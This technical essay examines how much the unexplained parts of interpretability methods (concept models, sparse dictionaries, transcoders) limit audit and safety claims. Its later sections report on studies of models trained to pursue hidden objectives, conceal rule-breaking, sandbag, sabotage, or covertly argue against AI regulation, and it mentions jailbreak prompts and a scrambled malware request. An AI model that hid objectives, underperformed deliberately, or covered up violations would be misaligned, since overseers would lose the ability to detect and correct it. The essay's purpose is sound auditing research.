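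CREAM restricts each answer to its relevant concepts, which lowered accuracy without a side channel to about 57%. Kalampalikis and colleagues count leakage only as accuracy above what the true concepts allow, so by their measure CREAM had none. It could still leak some information, with any gain in accuracy offset by losses from other causes.

A disagreement penalty can also encourage leakage, because information that moves from the side channel into the concept values no longer causes disagreement. Debot and Marra guard against this by rounding the concepts and by not using errors in the answer to train the concept predictor. Without these precautions, some of the improvement in SIS will probably come from leakage.

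The unexplained part can also move into unlabelled concepts when a measure counts them as explained. Steerling-8B's concept contribution counts them this way, which is how it could reach 100% in the trial without a residual.

With dictionaries, unexplained content can move into features that are more numerous or less specific. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a transcoder with JumpReLU, a common design that gives each feature its own activation threshold. It had the highest FVU of the four designs they compared, at 32%, but the second-highest replacement score. They attribute the high score to its 452 active features per token, which gave the graphs more paths that avoid error nodes. About 41% of its features had stopped firing, so the rest fired about twice as often, on average, as those in the transcoder with 360 active features per token. Features that fire more often are likely to be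 harder to describe precisely, though the study didn't test this.

Larger dictionaries can also split existing features instead of finding new ones. In Bushnaq and colleagues' per-layer transcoders, 57% of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one close match in a dictionary of about 32,000.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of dictionaries from different random starting points and counted the features that appeared in both. Increasing the dictionary size from 32,000 features to a million raised this number only from 9,800 to 22,000, and the shared features went from 30% of all activity to 14%.

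However, some of what dictionaries add is real. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to 1,500 specific two-word phrases. The best dictionary feature was most active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best individual neuron almost never was.

A smaller unexplained share is therefore better evidence of understanding when the designer also reports the relevant checks below, before and after the change.

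| Possible destination | What to report with the share |
|---|---|
| Named concepts | Accuracy from the concepts alone, compared with a classifier given their true values, and the share of answers that change when the concepts are rounded |
| Unlabelled concepts | The agreement rate with only the named concepts in place |
| More numerous or less specific features | Active features per token, how often each fires, and how well labels predict weak activations as well as strong ones |
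| Features found in only one training run | The share of activity from features that reappear in a second run |
| Transcoders that compensate for one another | KL divergence on original activations and on activations with earlier errors |
| Features that skip steps | The effect of disrupting the suspected intermediate step in the original model |

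## Deciding which audit and safety claims survive

How much an unexplained part matters depends on what an auditor wants to claim. Suppose a hospital model uses patients' records to decide whether to admit them, and it has a side channel as well as named concepts such as "low blood pressure". A single edit can show whether low blood pressure led the model to admit one particular patient. But an auditor can't settle whether the model ever takes account of how patients pay as long as the side channel could carry that information.

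### What each kind of claim needs

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | "Low blood pressure drove this decision" | The answer changes when someone edits that concept and nothing else | A concept value that carries more than its name |
| Sufficiency | "The named concepts account for the decisions" | High agreement in explained-only mode | Leakage into the concepts |
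| Absence | "The model does not use insurance status" | No part of the network passes that information on to the answer | Any unexplained part that could carry it |
| Control | "Suppress this concept and the behaviour stops" | The rate of the behaviour after the edit, in the deployed model | Another route to the same behaviour |
| Transfer | "This will hold for next year's patients" | The same tests on new inputs | An unexplained part that matters more on unfamiliar inputs |

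A presence claim can survive a large unexplained part because the test holds that part fixed. The model's answer is f(c, z), where c is the concepts and z is the side channel. If an auditor changes c to c′, leaves z alone and gets a different answer, the edit must have caused the difference. This is true whether z normally decides 5% of the answers or 95%. But the claim covers only one patient and one edit, and it doesn't show that the edited concept, such as blood pressure, was the main reason for the decision.

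An absence claim is much harder to support, because one overlooked path is enough to make it false. Suppose none of the model's concepts concerns insurance and the weights on them all look medically sensible. The side channel is computed from the whole record, so it could still encode insurance status, for instance from the patient's address. If the auditor can name the forbidden information, the best test is to make pairs of records that differ only in that information and compare the full model's answers. A probe on the side channel also helps, but a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. "There is no hidden objective" is harder still to support, since nobody can build pairs of inputs for an objective they haven't thought of. In a circuit analysis, the claim must also cover anything the graph omits without marking it with an error node, such as what causes the attention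 patterns.

Perfect agreement between the two modes would not show that the model ignores insurance status either. If insurance status has leaked into the value for "low blood pressure", both modes use that value and can give the same answer for every patient.

### A bound on how often the model breaks a rule

Some safety claims are only about what a model does, and here the agreement rate gives a guarantee. Suppose the input and the answer are enough to tell whether the model has broken a rule. Whenever the full model breaks it, explained-only mode either gives the same answer, and so breaks the rule too, or gives a different one. Therefore

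P(V) ≤ P(V₀) + P(D),

where V means that the full model breaks the rule, V₀ that explained-only mode breaks it, and D that the two modes disagree.

For example, the rule might be never to send home a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If explained-only mode breaks this rule for 0.1% of patients and the two modes agree on 97%, the full model breaks it for at most 0.1% + 3% = 3.1%. Almost all of this limit comes from the 3% disagreement, which the side channel causes. Halving the explained-only rate would lower the limit to 3.05%, while halving the disagreement would lower it to 1.6%.

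Sampling error weakens the guarantee. If the figures come from 1,000 patients, they represent one rule violation and 30 disagreements. The upper ends of the exact 95% intervals are 0.56% and 4.26%, so the limit rises to 4.8%.

For rare harms, the bound depends almost entirely on the disagreement rate. To guarantee at most one violation in 10,000 decisions, an auditor needs a disagreement rate below 0.01%. Even if the two modes never disagree in testing, showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent test inputs, because zero events in N trials gives an upper limit of about 3/N. The bound is even harder to meet for language models, since harm usually depends on a whole response. If explained-only mode matched each token 99% of the time, independently, it would reproduce only 13% of 200-token responses in full. The replacement models in published work match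 far fewer tokens than that, so the bound guarantees nothing for them.

The bound tightens if the auditor counts only the disagreements that could break the rule, which here are the cases where the full model sends a patient home and explained-only mode would admit them. If only 4 of the 30 disagreements are of this kind, the bound falls from 3.1% to 0.5%, before accounting for sampling error.

In many audits it is better to skip the bound and count violations in the full model. If the model sends home no patient with sepsis in 1,000 tests, the upper limit on its violation rate is about 0.3%, and the auditor can calculate this without explaining the model. The bound is more useful when checking each answer takes expensive expert review. Suppose a concept model applies a dozen learned rules, and doctors read and approve all of them. Explained-only mode then always follows an approved rule,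 and a computer can measure how often the full model disagrees with it on a million patients without further review by the doctors. The doctors' approval still doesn't cover mistakes in predicting the concepts.

### Inputs that someone chooses

All these figures are averages over a set of inputs, and an attacker can look for the inputs on which the model does worst. With a million patients, a 3% disagreement rate means 30,000 disagreements, and an attacker needs only one that they can repeat. If no input becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the violation rate can rise to at most k times the measured limit. A limit of 3.1% becomes useless at k = 33, where this bound exceeds 100%, and someone who sends the same prompt repeatedly can easily push k higher than that.

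The problem is more serious because dictionaries also tend to do worse on unusual inputs. In the clearest example, the scrambled malware request, error nodes covered nearly all of the jumbled words in Ameisen and colleagues' graph. They think the transcoder probably reconstructed the activations badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text.

One presence claim survives, which is that features related to refusal were active where the reply began. But the graph can't show whether the malware request or the strange spelling activated them. This matters for safety because a model that refuses in response to the spelling might comply with the same request spelled normally. A simple behavioural test would separate the two explanations better than the graph does. The auditor could send harmless requests in the same jumbled spelling and see whether the model refuses those too.

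Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured a similar loss across thousands of prompts. They trained linear probes to detect harmful intent from the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Others contained a harmful text inside a harmless task, such as counting its words. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the probes had not seen.

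Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On the new kinds of prompt, a probe on the raw activations scored about 0.999. A probe on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower, so it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. On held-out prompts of the familiar kind, the gap was only 0.0018, so an auditor who tested the autoencoder on those alone would have concluded that it kept everything relevant to harmful intent.

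Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the gap on new prompts only to 0.039. Smith and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction discards relevant information. That is the most likely explanation, but the reconstruction might instead keep the information in a form that makes a misleading pattern easier for the probe to learn. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would help distinguish these explanations. Probes on small sets of features also did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompts, although about 20 features were enough to fit the training prompts and classify similar ones.

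Parallel work on other tasks was also discouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that comparisons with strong simple methods expose the shortcomings of current dictionaries. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks. A monitor for a known danger should therefore usually use the raw activations, which include whatever the dictionary leaves out.

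### Audits for hidden objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had deliberately trained into a model. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective instead of 47 separate habits.

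Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | None after more than 70 |

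The key discovery was the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of a collection of 4.5 million texts. Team 1's only active researcher gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant shows potentially concerning behaviours, and looked at which dictionary features became active. One feature concerned biases in reward models, and the training texts that activated it led the researcher to the documents. Team 3 found them without a dictionary by starting the model's replies with the opening of a supposedly hidden scratchpad. The continuations mentioned reward models and an invented Oxford study.

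This finding doesn't depend on how much of the network the dictionary covered. Once auditors have the documents, they can read them and ask the model about the Oxford study, and the model will list all 52 flaws. Marks and colleagues later found that team 1 could have used an ordinary search by meaning instead of the dictionary feature, although features worked better for some other queries. The teams differed too much in size and experience to rank the tools by how long each team took. The task may also have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the training data, because it stated the crucial facts outright.

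Team 4's result is a reason for caution about claims that a model lacks some property. After more than 70 hours, the team had identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and had not found their cause. It could have truthfully reported that "no hidden objective was found" even though the model had one.

How much a clean audit result should reassure anyone depends on the detection rate, s, which is how often the audit finds a hidden objective when there is one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 1 − s. For example, if the chance was 10% before the audit and the detection rate is 50%, a clean result lowers the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 18, which is still a 5.3% chance.

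Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) estimate such rates in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it, then had an AI agent investigate every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which used a second model to generate varied prompts, raised this above 50%. The scoring was lenient, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right. The experiment also doesn't estimate a detection rate for kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

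Sparse autoencoders gave the agent only limited help overall, but in one case they led it to a behaviour it had otherwise missed. Some of the models subtly argued against AI regulation, and in one group of these the agent never found the behaviour by conversation alone. When it received a list of the features most active over 50 ordinary prompts, it saw a cluster about AI governance, guessed what this meant and confirmed the guess with further questions, so the resulting presence claim had its own behavioural test. In other models, the same kind of list did not lead the agent to the hidden behaviour, so an unremarkable feature list is poor evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

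The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar asymmetry in an auditing game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes and sparse autoencoders helped identify sandbagging, but they were fragile and sometimes missed it. Anthropic has also tested its own audits in a blind game, using three models trained to sabotage the company's work during internal use. Anthropic did not train them to hide the sabotage, so even a perfect detection rate would not carry over to a model that does hide it.

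### Dictionary features in system cards

Laboratories now cite dictionary features in system cards, the reports they publish on new models, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). According to an outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and used gradients to find the features that most influenced the behaviour in question. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". A companion summary, *Overview*, reports that features for concealment and manipulation were active when earlier versions of the model broke rules and covered it up.

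These are presence claims, so a large error term doesn't undermine them. If the labels fit, they make it less likely that the cover-ups were innocent mistakes. But activity alone doesn't show that a feature caused the behaviour, because a concealment feature can also be active when the model processes text about concealment, or represents it as an option but doesn't act on it. Gradients are some evidence of a causal role, but only editing the feature would test it.

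The same dictionary supports the claim that other incidents involved no concealment much less strongly. It covers one layer, and the relevant computation may leave no readable trace there. The researchers trained it on a snapshot from the model's later training, so any further training could have changed what the features respond to. To support that claim, an auditor would need to know the dictionary's error on the final model and on the incidents themselves, and its detection rate on known cases of concealment.

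The full model's behaviour is more direct evidence for claims about overall conduct. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic uses behavioural tests to compare Mythos 5 with an earlier model and finds the two roughly comparable. Such tests run the whole network, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is the main reason for also wanting evidence from inside the network.

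### Suppressing a harmful behaviour

Guide Labs demonstrated control, rather than just auditing, with Steerling-8B, its language model with a built-in concept layer. The company took harmful requests from a public dataset, on topics including weapons and self-harm. It suppressed concepts that were active during harmful responses and copied in the concept pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that." The share of requests that produced a harmful response fell from 80% to 29%.

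The evidence supports the claim that the edits reduce harmful responses, but not that they stop the behaviour, because the remaining rate was more than a third of the original. Guide Labs also reports that the edits did more than training on 10,000 corrective examples. However, it trained a different model, Llama-8B, on those examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

Successful suppression is also weaker evidence about causes than it appears. Copying in the pattern of a refusal should produce a refusal to almost any request, including one for a cake recipe. To show that the edits target harm, the test would have to measure refusals of harmless requests as well. The suppression method that Madsen and colleagues describe has a similar problem. It pushes the hidden states away from the concept and also lowers the score of every token that the concept promotes:

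new score = old score − s · max(0, a),

where s is the strength of the suppression and a is how strongly the concept promotes that token. The max leaves other tokens alone. Without it, suppressing a concept for publishing raised the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints". This step works partly as a word filter. It would make "detonator" less likely even if the model had chosen the word for reasons unrelated to the suppressed concept.

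In the audit half of the demonstration, Guide Labs goes beyond its evidence when it writes that it traces harmful responses to the training documents that shaped them. The method looks for documents with a similar meaning, and Madsen and colleagues state that it is not a causal account. A matching document may have had no effect on the response, for example if hundreds of others taught the model the same thing. The audit can still claim that the training data contained similar text.

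### Proofs that assume the worst

Unlike a test on sampled inputs, a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of networks to prove how accurate those networks are. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLPs, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The mechanism is well understood. The model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies the number it attends to most.

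Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip most of this work, but must assume the worst case for everything unexplained. A proof that separated the network into its main paths took about four million times less computation and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. One that relied more on the explanation took another 16 times less computation and guaranteed 70.2%, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

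The gap between these guarantees and the true accuracy shows how much harder a proof is to satisfy than a test in explained-only mode. One small part of the network responds to the order of the numbers, which is irrelevant to the task. Setting this part's effect on attention to zero changed accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%, so it would count as harmless noise in a test, but a short proof still has to allow for it.

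Small errors also compound in a worst-case proof. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of three matrices with a simple approximation, each error was small. But the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real combined error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. If so, a useful proof for a language model with a transcoder error at every layer is probably a long way off, even if removing those errors did little harm on average.

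Even the 95.3% guarantee would not protect against an attacker, because it allows the model to fail on up to 4.7% of inputs and an attacker could choose those inputs.

### Whether a partial explanation is enough for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a dictionary can be very useful despite what it leaves out. They distinguish between acting on a concept someone has already chosen and discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The disappointing results, including those from Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 detection tasks, concern chosen concepts, for which other methods can use the full activations. A dictionary can help with discovery because it provides a long list of candidate concepts, whereas someone has to choose what a probe should detect.

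Errors in a dictionary's list of features matter less for discovery because researchers can check what they find without the dictionary. In one example, researchers use features to find topics that might attract readers to news headlines. If a feature points to "protests", they can label the headlines directly and test whether the topic predicts readership. The feature is therefore useful even if it misses half of the headlines about protests.

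The evidence from audits supports much of this. Team 1 needed only one good lead, and so did the agent that found the models opposed to regulation. Smith and colleagues used dictionary features to discover that their harmless prompts included questions while their harmful ones were all instructions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the dictionary probably improved the raw-activation probe that outperformed it.

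The argument doesn't extend to a search that finds nothing. A dictionary contains only the concepts it has learned, and dictionaries learn common concepts more reliably than rare ones. The objectives that most worry safety researchers may be rare in ordinary text and active only in unusual situations. So an auditor who has checked every feature on the list can't conclude that the list was complete.

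Some discoveries are also hard to check independently. Anyone can see whether a headline mentions a protest, but no text annotation shows whether a model is planning to deceive its user. In such cases, the feature label has to lead to a prediction about behaviour, as it did with the models opposed to regulation. Without one, the audit report should treat the label as a hypothesis.

### A template for stating coverage

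An audit report can state its coverage in a short table for each main claim. The example below uses invented results for the hospital model. For a circuit analysis, the agreement entry should give the top-token match and the KL divergence when every MLP is replaced, and the network entry should note that attention was frozen.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Its exact wording and its kind | Sufficiency: the named concepts account for at least 95% of decisions |
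| Inputs | Where they came from, how many, and whether anyone tried to find bad cases | 1,000 patients drawn at random from one hospital; no altered records |
| Part of the network | Where the explanation starts and stops | From the concepts to the answer, but not from the record to the concepts |
| Unexplained part | What it is and what replaced it in the test | Side channel, replaced with values from 100 other patients |
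| Agreement | The rate with its interval, and the kinds of answer that changed | 97.0% (95.7% to 98.0%); 4 of the 30 changes were patients whom only the full model sent home |
| Leakage | How the test kept hidden information out of the concepts | Concepts rounded to yes or no, and trained without errors from the answer |
| Content | What the auditor looked for in the unexplained part, and what turned up | A probe on the side channel predicted insurance status with 71% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |
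| Edits | The predictions written down beforehand, and the failures | Correcting one to five concepts moved the answer as predicted in 182 of 200 cases and made it worse in 6 |
| Violations | A direct count in the full model, or the bound if a count is impractical | No patient with sepsis sent home in 1,000 tests, so a rate below about 0.3% |
| Detection rate | How often the same audit found problems planted on purpose | 6 of 10 planted rules |
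| Unsupported claims | What a reader might wrongly infer | That the model ignores insurance status, or that the results hold for other hospitals or altered records |
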